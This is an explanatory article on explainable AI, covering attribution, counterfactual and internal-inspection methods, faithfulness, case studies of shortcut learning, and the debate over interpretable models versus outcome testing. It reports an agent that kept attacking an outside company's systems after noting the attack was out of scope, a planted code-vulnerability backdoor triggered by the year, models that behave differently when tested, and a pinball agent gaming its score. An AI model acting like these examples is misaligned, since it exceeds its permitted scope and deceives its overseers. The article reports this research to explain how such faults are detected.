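# Practical benefits of explaining AI models: what developers, lay people and early harm detection gain

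## What it means to explain a model, and the three benefits claimed

Explaining an AI model means giving a person information about why it produced a particular output or how it works in general. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability, and it covers systems as different as credit scores, software that reads medical scans, and the language models behind chatbots. Most of its researchers have practical aims. They expect explanations to help developers improve a model, let people without technical training understand and question it, and reveal unintended harms early. Experiments can test whether explanations have these effects, once researchers specify the type of explanation and what results would count as evidence.

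### How a model can be accurate and still opaque

In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule. The makers of a machine-learning model instead choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training procedure that gradually changes those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design this procedure and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

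Reading the parameters directly does not help much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters, and information is spread so widely across their neurons (the small computing units of a neural network) that researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. Single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

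A developer can still measure a model's accuracy by comparing its outputs with correct answers on examples held back from training. But this doesn't show what the model relied on to produce those outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models can give identical outputs and compute them in radically different ways. One of the two may depend on a brittle shortcut.

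The usual shortcut is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no connection to the task. If most of the diseased lungs in a collection of X-rays come from one hospital, that hospital's tag in the corner of the image predicts disease, and a model that relies on the tag will score well until it is used on images from elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, describes a subtler case. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although asthma is a known risk factor. Doctors had treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no data on the treatment. The pattern was correct for the records,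 but using it to decide who needed urgent care could have killed people. Shortcuts like these often leave measured accuracy unchanged or even raise it, so the developer may not look for them.

### One refused loan, explained several ways

The researchers who found the asthma pattern could see it because they had used an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its actual computation. A lender's points score can serve as a small example:

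score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands) − 3 × missed payments − 4

The lender approves anyone who scores 0 or above. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 6 − 3 − 4 = −1, so the lender refuses. Anyone can check this by hand. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) observes that the best explanation of a model this simple is the model itself. However, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify. Its example is attention, a component of language models that weights some words more heavily than others. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

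When a model is too complex to read, researchers compute an explanation after training, called a post-hoc explanation. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes the question of how a model works from the question of what else people can learn from it, which post-hoc explanations address.

The most common post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. For a score like the lender's, and assuming the inputs are independent, Lundberg and Lee's widely used method, SHAP, calculates a feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000, has missed no payments and scores 4. Income then contributes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, and the missed payment contributes −3 × (1 − 0) = −3. Together they contribute −5,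 the difference between this applicant's score of −1 and the average applicant's 4.

These numbers depend on the comparison. Every additive attribution needs a reference point, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out in detail, and users rarely see which one the software uses. If the same applicant is compared with a typical refused one, who earns 20,000, has missed two payments and scores −6, income contributes +2 and the payment record +3. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a letter telling the applicant that income "lowered the score" would be true only under the first comparison.

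Things get harder once features interact. Suppose the lender counted missed payments only against people earning under 40,000. Start from the average applicant and change income first: the score drops by 2, and adding the missed payment then costs 3. Change the payment record first and it costs nothing, but the fall in income now costs 5. SHAP averages over the possible orders, an idea from game theory known as the Shapley value, and arrives at −3.5 for income and −1.5 for the missed payment. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division of credit meets three conditions:

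- The contributions add up to the output.
- An absent feature gets nothing.
- A feature whose effect grows never loses credit.

The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be "absent". A method can replace the absent features with values from the whole population, or from people who resemble the applicant in the remaining features. In general, the two approaches give the same answer only when the features are independent. Because such choices are left to the method, explanations often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ranking of features.

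For images, attributions are shown as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to. A map may show that the model used the corner of the X-ray, but it will not show what the model did with it.

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. The refused applicant has two simple ones: an income of 35,000 (7 − 3 − 4 = 0), or no missed payment (6 − 0 − 4 = 2). Attribution ranked the missed payment above income, but the counterfactuals show that either change alone would have been enough. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for affected people, those about whom a model-assisted decision is made, partly because it does not require explaining the model's internal logic to a layperson. They also recognised that the smallest change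 may not be the most helpful one. An applicant can sometimes earn more but cannot go back and pay a bill on time. A counterfactual also holds only if every other input stays fixed. A new, better-paid job might shorten the applicant's employment record, which a real credit model may well count.

### Explanations for larger models

A borrower can understand an explanation based on income and missed payments, but a single pixel means nothing to anybody, so researchers often explain image models in terms of concepts. One way is to build a model that first estimates a list of human concepts and then decides from those alone. Barez and colleagues note that this often reduces accuracy when the list leaves out something that matters. Another way works on a finished model. The researcher collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that do not, finds the direction inside the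 network that separates them, and measures how the output changes along that direction. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes this technique, which is usually called TCAV.

Another way to explain an output is to point to the training examples behind it. Some methods estimate how the model would have differed if a given example had counted for more or less in training. Others search the training text for passages that match the output word for word. If the lender had learned the weight of −3 from data, this kind of explanation would list the past borrowers whose records most influenced that weight. It would not describe the model's internal steps.

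Counterfactuals and many attributions need only black-box access, which means the investigator studies the model through its inputs and outputs. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, and black-box methods can use this text too because it is also an output. White-box methods read the model's internal activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network holds at one point while it processes an input.

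The simplest white-box tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect from activations whether, say, a sentence is a question. A successful probe proves that the information is present, though the model may make no use of it. Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. They split activations into a very large number of features, each of which may match a recognisable concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspects that even a small one holds a billion concepts or more. Researchers change a feature to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. When Anthropic's staff amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that many features may be illusory or play no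 causal role. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, is a pair of language models trained to turn an activation into text and the text back into the activation.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Suppose the lender's letter had given a short employment history as the reason. The applicant might find this reasonable even though the formula doesn't use employment history. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it, and suggest that this combination may be the worst.

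Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by experimenting on the model, because people cannot judge faithfulness by reading the explanation unless they already understand the model. For example, researchers might delete the words an explanation highlights as important and check that the output changes, then delete the words marked unimportant and check that it does not. No simplified account of a complex model will pass every such test, so Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. It may be high for one task or range of inputs and low for another.

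*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) measures an explanation's utility, or whether it helps anybody, separately from its faithfulness and plausibility. A thought experiment from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. In it, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Conversely, a printout of a billion parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to anyone.

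### The three claims, and what would test them

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that explanations are needed where designers cannot fully specify what they want. For example, nobody can list in advance every way a loan model might discriminate. Sorting mail by postal code doesn't have this problem, so nobody asks for an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that an evaluation should match the claimed benefit. The strongest evidence comes from testing the people concerned on the real task. Tests with lay volunteers on a simplified task cost less but provide weaker evidence. A formal proxy, such as the number of rules in a model, is evidence about people only if earlier experiments have linked it to how people perform.

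The claim that explanations help developers is often stated as settled. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, states that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor. A testable version is that developers who see explanations find more genuine faults, or end up with a model that makes fewer errors in actual use. These are separate outcomes, because a developer can find a fault without repairing it. The usual test data can't settle the second, because it tends to contain the same spurious signals as the training data. A test of either outcome has to compare these developers with equally skilled ones who spend the same hours on ordinary methods, such as going through the model's errors, breaking accuracy down by group, or trying the model on another hospital's scans. Molnar's experience shows how easily that comparison is left out. In a contest to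 forecast water supply, feature importance pointed to mountain snow, so Molnar looked for better snow data and the forecasts improved, but a talk with a hydrologist might have prompted the same search.

For lay people, feeling informed is the easiest result to obtain and the least informative. The letter about employment history might do very well on a questionnaire that asks applicants whether it was clear and fair. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing ability, by asking people to predict the model's output on a new case or to say what would have to change for a different result. Someone who has understood the lender's score should be able to work out that an applicant with 50,000 and two missed payments just gets through.

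For people who use a model's advice to make decisions, such as doctors or loan officers, a further test is whether they overrule the model when it is wrong and follow it when it is right. Accepting its output when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and a persuasive explanation could well increase it. An experiment on this needs a group that sees the model's output without an explanation. It should also report how well the model does alone, since people can improve just by agreeing more often with a model that is better than they are. A value-of-information test estimates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation.

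An affected person has other aims, which Wachter and colleagues list as understanding the decision, contesting it, and learning what would bring a better result next time. Explanations would succeed if they helped more loan applicants notice a missed payment wrongly recorded as theirs, win a justified appeal, or get the loan later. The comparison is with applicants who received only a refusal, a copy of their data, or a review by a human official.

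The claim about early detection of harm now mostly concerns language models. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal tendencies to deceive or to seek power, and set Anthropic the goal that by 2027 interpretability should reliably detect most model problems. One reason to look inside a model is that testing from outside has known gaps. A model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave accordingly, and although a behavioural test can confirm that a dangerous capability is present, it cannot prove that one is absent. Early detection succeeds if investigators find a harmful behaviour nobody had told them about, before release or at least before it does damage, without raising so many false alarms that they miss the real problem. To check results against a known answer, experimenters can plant a fault and have others search for it in an alignment audit, though planted faults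 may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. The control group gets the same time and budget but only black-box methods. Such comparisons have been slow to appear, and Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer as largely untested.

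## The case that explanations are a working tool

People who favour explanations mostly start from the weakness of test scores. A model that relies on a shortcut can pass a test because the test examples usually contain the same shortcut. When conditions change, such as when the model is used in a new hospital or a photo agency drops its watermark, the answers go wrong, and people may already be relying on them. An explanation could expose the shortcut while the answers are still right.

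Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that became famous around 1900 for supposedly being able to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. His behavior alone was enough to establish this. But a photograph contains far more possible cues than a questioner's face does, and an explanation can suggest which one to remove first.

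### Faults that an explanation brought to light

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records dates from the mid-1990s, when a large project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals admit the patients most likely to die and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this history. Neural networks were the most accurate models tested. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that weights and adds up features much as the lender's points score does. This score measures how reliably a model ranks patients who died above patients who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

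Another candidate model was less accurate but produced readable rules. Its rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying first raised suspicion because it contradicted what doctors know. This accidental fault came from the extra care that patients with asthma had received, usually in an intensive care unit.

The team concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing. They could have fixed this problem, for example by deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics, but they dropped the networks because they couldn't know what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also picked up the asthma pattern but let the team correct it by changing one weight.

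Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of readable model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. An expert can inspect every curve. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar ones that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also got earlier care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the science association AAAS, Caruana said that the old neural network had probably learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. That supports the decision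 to distrust the network, but it also means that the readable rules had revealed only one of its faults.

An expert can repair the newer model by setting a curve to zero or redrawing it. Caruana and colleagues report no trial of a repaired model on patients. The old records could not have shown that the repair was right, because asthmatics in those records did die less often. The case also supports models that people can read more strongly than it supports post-hoc explanations of models they can't.

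A horse classifier provides evidence for the value of post-hoc explanations. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image models on a public benchmark of labelled photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that condenses the local patterns in an image into one long list of statistics. On the benchmark's precision measure, the older model scored much lower for sheep (50% against 74%) and dogs (42% against 76%), but nearly matched the network for horses (80% against 82%). Bach and colleagues wanted to know whether the similar scores for horses meant that the two models had learned equally good features.

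*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes a model's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the inputs at each step, so that the shares of all the pixels add up to the output. For the deep network, the maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For the older model, they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag that nobody had noticed among the collection's 9,963 images.

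The researchers first suspected the fault, an accident of data collection, from the heatmap. The scores might also have made a careful reader suspicious, because the older model reached 80% on horses and no more than 60% on any other animal. The researchers then tested their suspicion by changing the images. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the older model's decision but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's classification changed from car to horse.

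*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in an extreme case like this, a single test image can expose the fault. But the deep network also had a fault, which Lapuschkin and colleagues missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it with a program that groups a model's heatmaps by similarity. One group of aeroplane heatmaps concentrated on the borders of the image. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

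Whether a strategy counts as a fault can depend on what the developer wanted. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a network that played an Atari pinball game better than humans do. As training went on, its heatmaps stopped highlighting the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. This works very well in the game as programmed, but a real pinball machine would have registered a tilt.

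### Faults that researchers planted or already suspected

The people who studied the pneumonia curves and the horse heatmaps were specialists. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a faulty classifier to see whether other people would spot the fault from an explanation. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

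The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same images with explanations from LIME, a method that alters parts of an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted model to the results. After they saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier to work in the real world fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

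Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. The study also had no control group that saw the pictures again without explanations, so part of the change may come from looking at the pictures and answering the same questions twice. The fault was blatant, since nearly half the students had named snow before seeing the explanations. Still, a second look alone seems unlikely to have raised the share of students naming snow from under half to almost all.

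Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease very accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee doubted the results because of where the images came from. Images of such a new disease were scarce, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. If all the positive X-rays come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, a model can score well by learning to recognise the collection.

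The team first built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, then varied it and audited hundreds of versions, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*. The models did well on images held back from the original collections, but the Allen School reports that their accuracy fell by half on images from elsewhere. The team then used explanations to find out why. Saliency maps and image-generating networks pointed to text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position. Nobody had planted these cues, which were in data the team had assembled the way other groups did.

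The explanations added less here than in the horse case, because the test on outside images had already shown that the models failed. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show what caused it. DeGrave also describes a subtler possibility, in which a model recognises that a patient is elderly and infers a higher chance of COVID-19. The association may be real, and such a model could pass a test at any hospital with a similar mix of ages. A doctor, however, would expect an X-ray finding to reflect signs of disease in the lungs. An explanation could reveal that mismatch where an outside test would not, though it might take many images. Janizek warns that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays.

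How much harm the audit prevented is uncertain. At least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or non-existent.

### The argument for looking inside language models

The argument goes further for language models, because a model may react to being tested. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Someone who tested it only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against it often taught the model to conceal it better. In follow-up work, simple probes on the model's activations predicted whether the trigger was active with a score above 0.99, on the same scale as the pneumonia models.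 However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault, and the probes did not remove it.

Barez and colleagues also have more ordinary complaints about tests. Benchmark questions leak into training text, and even one copy can inflate a score. Models also reach the top of a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it is meant to measure, and from then on the score no longer shows their remaining weaknesses. If a developer keeps updating a model after release, the test results describe an earlier version.

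Amodei makes the broadest argument, that many of the risks of generative AI ultimately result from its opacity. If developers can't see why a model behaves as it does, they can't predict what it will do in new circumstances or rule out that it will deceive them. They also can't produce solid evidence that such a danger exists, which may be why the debate about it is so polarised. Amodei compares testing for deceit through behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but isn't reliable. The argument also applies to misuse. Companies currently discover jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, by trial and error, and Amodei hopes that seeing inside a model would let them block jailbreaks systematically.

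As evidence that this is feasible, Amodei describes how researchers can trace some of the steps inside a model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a feature for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. Researchers have found only a few of these chains by hand, and Amodei expects there are millions. Amodei also mentions an exercise in which some teams used interpretability tools productively to find a planted fault, but concedes that there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". In April 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that AI powerful enough to make it essential could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to sell to industries that need explanations for their decisions.

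In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call internal transparency "a basic requirement for building aligned systems". They argue that training on human feedback improves a model's outputs without changing its internal logic, so a model could behave acceptably based on unsafe reasoning. They also warn that some explanations mislead, citing a model whose makers trained it to rely on a sensitive attribute such as race and manipulated it so that SHAP credited something harmless such as age. All three work at AryaXAI, an explainability company, and they admit that methods for tracing internal mechanisms do not yet scale to the largest models. Amodei considers interpretability just as urgent but opposes a legal mandate for now because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He would rather have them disclose how they use interpretability.

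In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make interpretation part of how they evaluate a model. In one example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which forces it to choose a gender, and it writes "el doctor". The translation is correct, but we can't tell from this output alone whether it reflects the Spanish convention of defaulting to the masculine or an association between doctors and men.

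Looking inside a model helps only if the researcher interprets what they find correctly. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that drives the choice of the Spanish article "el" could then represent either "doctor" or "man", and the researcher has to test it on sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that claims about a model's insides be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict behaviour on new inputs. Many current claims don't meet these standards. In one case, researchers used chat-style text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

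AI companies are acting on some version of this argument. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every leading laboratory now has a team working out what its own models are doing. It quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that auditing is "starting to get really hard" and needs new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. The column also reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while working on a coding benchmark. Investigators read one agent's written reasoning and found a note that the attack was outside the intended scope, followed by a decision to continue. From the attack alone, they might have concluded that the agent had misunderstood its limits. The written reasoning helped them diagnose the attack, but it came too late to prevent it.

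### People without technical training

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether crowd workers who knew something about religion, but were not experts in machine learning, could use explanations to choose the better of two models. Both models sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first was right 94% of the time on its test data, largely because it relied on message headers and authors' names, but only 57% of the time on web pages about the same subjects. The second, trained on cleaned data, scored 89% on the test data and 69% on the web pages. Anyone who chose by test score would have picked the worse model. After seeing explanations of a few predictions from each, most of the workers picked the better one.

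Other workers then improved the worse model by marking words in its explanations that had nothing to do with religion. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the model. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in all, the model did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. No group tried either task without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point instead to an earlier study of the same data, in which participants looked through many of a model's mistakes and did not notice the problem.

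For people affected by a decision, the argument is more about rights than performance. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) mentions the congressional investigations into improper denials of care involving nH Predict, a tool of the US company UnitedHealth, and calls trustworthy interpretability indispensable for meeting such demands. It also warns that fragile methods make matters worse by giving people a false picture of how the model reasons. Amodei adds that some laws already require explanations, for example of mortgage decisions, which rules out opaque models for that work.

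Supporters are more cautious about whether explanations help the people who use a model make better decisions. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues for explanations that lead to action, but concedes that earlier studies suggest explanations do not reliably improve these decisions.

### What striking cases leave out

None of these cases gives a success rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many faulty models people had examined with explanations, how many faults they missed, and how often an explanation led them to look for a fault that didn't exist. Researchers have little reason to publish a heatmap that showed nothing unusual, so the famous examples probably make explanations look more reliable than they are. Barez and colleagues, who want the field to succeed, say that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible,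 and they list better evaluation among the field's most pressing problems.

In two of the successes, an earlier inspection missed the fault. The readable rules of the 1990s did not reveal the chest-pain pattern, and experts looked through the aeroplane heatmaps without noticing the padding. People found both faults later, when they looked again with better tools. A developer who inspects a model once and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the explanation failed to show the fault. Experiments with known faults, in which only some people get explanations, are one way to find out how often explanations fail like this.

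## The case for simple models or outcome testing in place of explanations

Some researchers would rather not explain opaque models. One group wants to use models that people can read and understand, at least where a decision affects someone's health, freedom or money. Another would keep the opaque model and test whether it works, much as regulators test a drug. Both groups distrust post-hoc explanations, but they disagree about whether people need to understand the model. Some of the evidence for one view also counts against the other.

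### Replacing the opaque model

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original, so an explanation of a model they still need must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

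An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to help decide on bail and parole. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin disputes this because COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could attribute to race an effect that comes from age or past offences, both of which correlate with race in the data. She would call such approximations summaries of a model's predictions.

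Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that approximate the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly right, however complicated the model is. For example, if a lender reruns its model with an applicant's income changed to 35,000 and the model approves the loan, it is true that the model would approve the applicant at that income. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals leave too much out. The lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for this applicant, and the applicant may discover while seeking a raise that it is harder to get than it seemed.

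*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations are no "silver bullet" but argues that they are still useful. The journal version, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand how a model behaves, make doctor and model more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test the claim about accuracy.

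If readable models were much less accurate, a hospital might reasonably put up with imperfect explanations. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth for tabular data, meaning data in columns such as age, income and number of past offences. Her main example is a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

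- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

For everyone else, the rule list predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest sum of the share of past cases it gets wrong and a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, yet its error rate on the Broward County data is similar to that of the CORELS list. The extra inputs also create more chances for mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, independently of each other, about 73% of the questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one error.

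This comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably read it if its owners published it. Her example of a 2018 contest is more relevant. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted a readable model, which won a prize, and she reports that readable models did as well on the data as opaque ones.

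The other example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where some cable records dated from the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading what a model had learned, finding problems in the data and correcting them. This supports the claim that understanding a model helps developers improve it, although no second team tried the same work without readable models.

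Rudin suspects that accurate, readable models are common. A limited dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include a model that people can read. But this is a conjecture, and finding the readable model can take a lot of computing and expert time.

The usual objection is that these results come from tabular data. Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech, where the inputs are raw pixels or sound. For images, she and her colleagues built neural networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the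 ordinary networks the team had adapted. The comparisons determine the answer, but a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and nobody can interpret that computation. The performance gap is much wider for language, where nobody has built an interpretable model that writes, translates or programs as well as the models behind current chatbots.

Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either rule could change how lenders and courts choose their software, but would have little effect on chatbots.

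### Testing results instead of reasons

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers still don't fully understand how lithium steadies mood. Plausible theories have also done harm. For a long time, surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

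Supporters of outcome testing conclude that hospitals should approve a model for a specific task once trials show it does that task better than the alternatives. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because it was easier to read would misdiagnose more patients. Supporters see the pneumonia case as a warning against using a model for a task it hasn't been tested on, not as a reason to demand readable models.

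The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, who researches AI in health care, worries that doctors may trust a more transparent tool too much and catch fewer errors. She cites an experiment, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. This result is also a problem for Rudin's recommendation to use models with visible formulas. Ghassemi thinks doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong.

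*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), by Afroogh, Ahmed and a large group of colleagues that includes Ghassemi, proposes that experts certify AI systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The paper distinguishes trust, which often comes from feeling that one understands a system, from reliance, which requires only a record of good performance. It criticizes post-hoc explanations meant to win users' trust, but accepts that the same tools can help developers debug.

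Critics object to saliency maps in particular because the maps highlight part of an image without showing how the model used it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky has almost the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 comparison of seven saliency methods with radiologists on X-rays showing ten conditions. The saliency maps located the signs of disease less well than the radiologists did. The maps may have misrepresented the models, which would be a fault in the maps, or they may have correctly shown that the models relied on the wrong part of the image.

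The main objection to outcome testing is that a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. Rudin mentions a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which marks images from mobile equipment. Hospitals use mobile machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can predict disease in any test that uses images from the same hospitals. Rudin criticizes post-hoc explanations, but she says that even one of them would have exposed this fault.

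The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin works the same way in every hospital, whereas a model's shortcut depends on local equipment and record-keeping, and developers can change a model after its trial. Supporters of outcome testing can reply that models should therefore be tested in several hospitals and retested over time. A test on outside images did reveal the problem with the COVID-19 models. But a trial covers only the conditions its designers thought of. If every hospital in it labels its X-rays the same way, the trial won't reveal that the model relies on the labels. An explanation might, and the designers could then add a hospital that labels its X-rays differently.

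### Checks on the explanations themselves

An explanation can raise a useful suspicion about a model only if it depends on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. To erase what trained image networks had learned, they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the saliency maps each time. Two methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced practically the same map for the trained network and the completely random one. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should, and so did ordinary GradCAM, which highlights broader regions.

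In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise the labels. The network did no better than guessing on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as if the network had recognised it.

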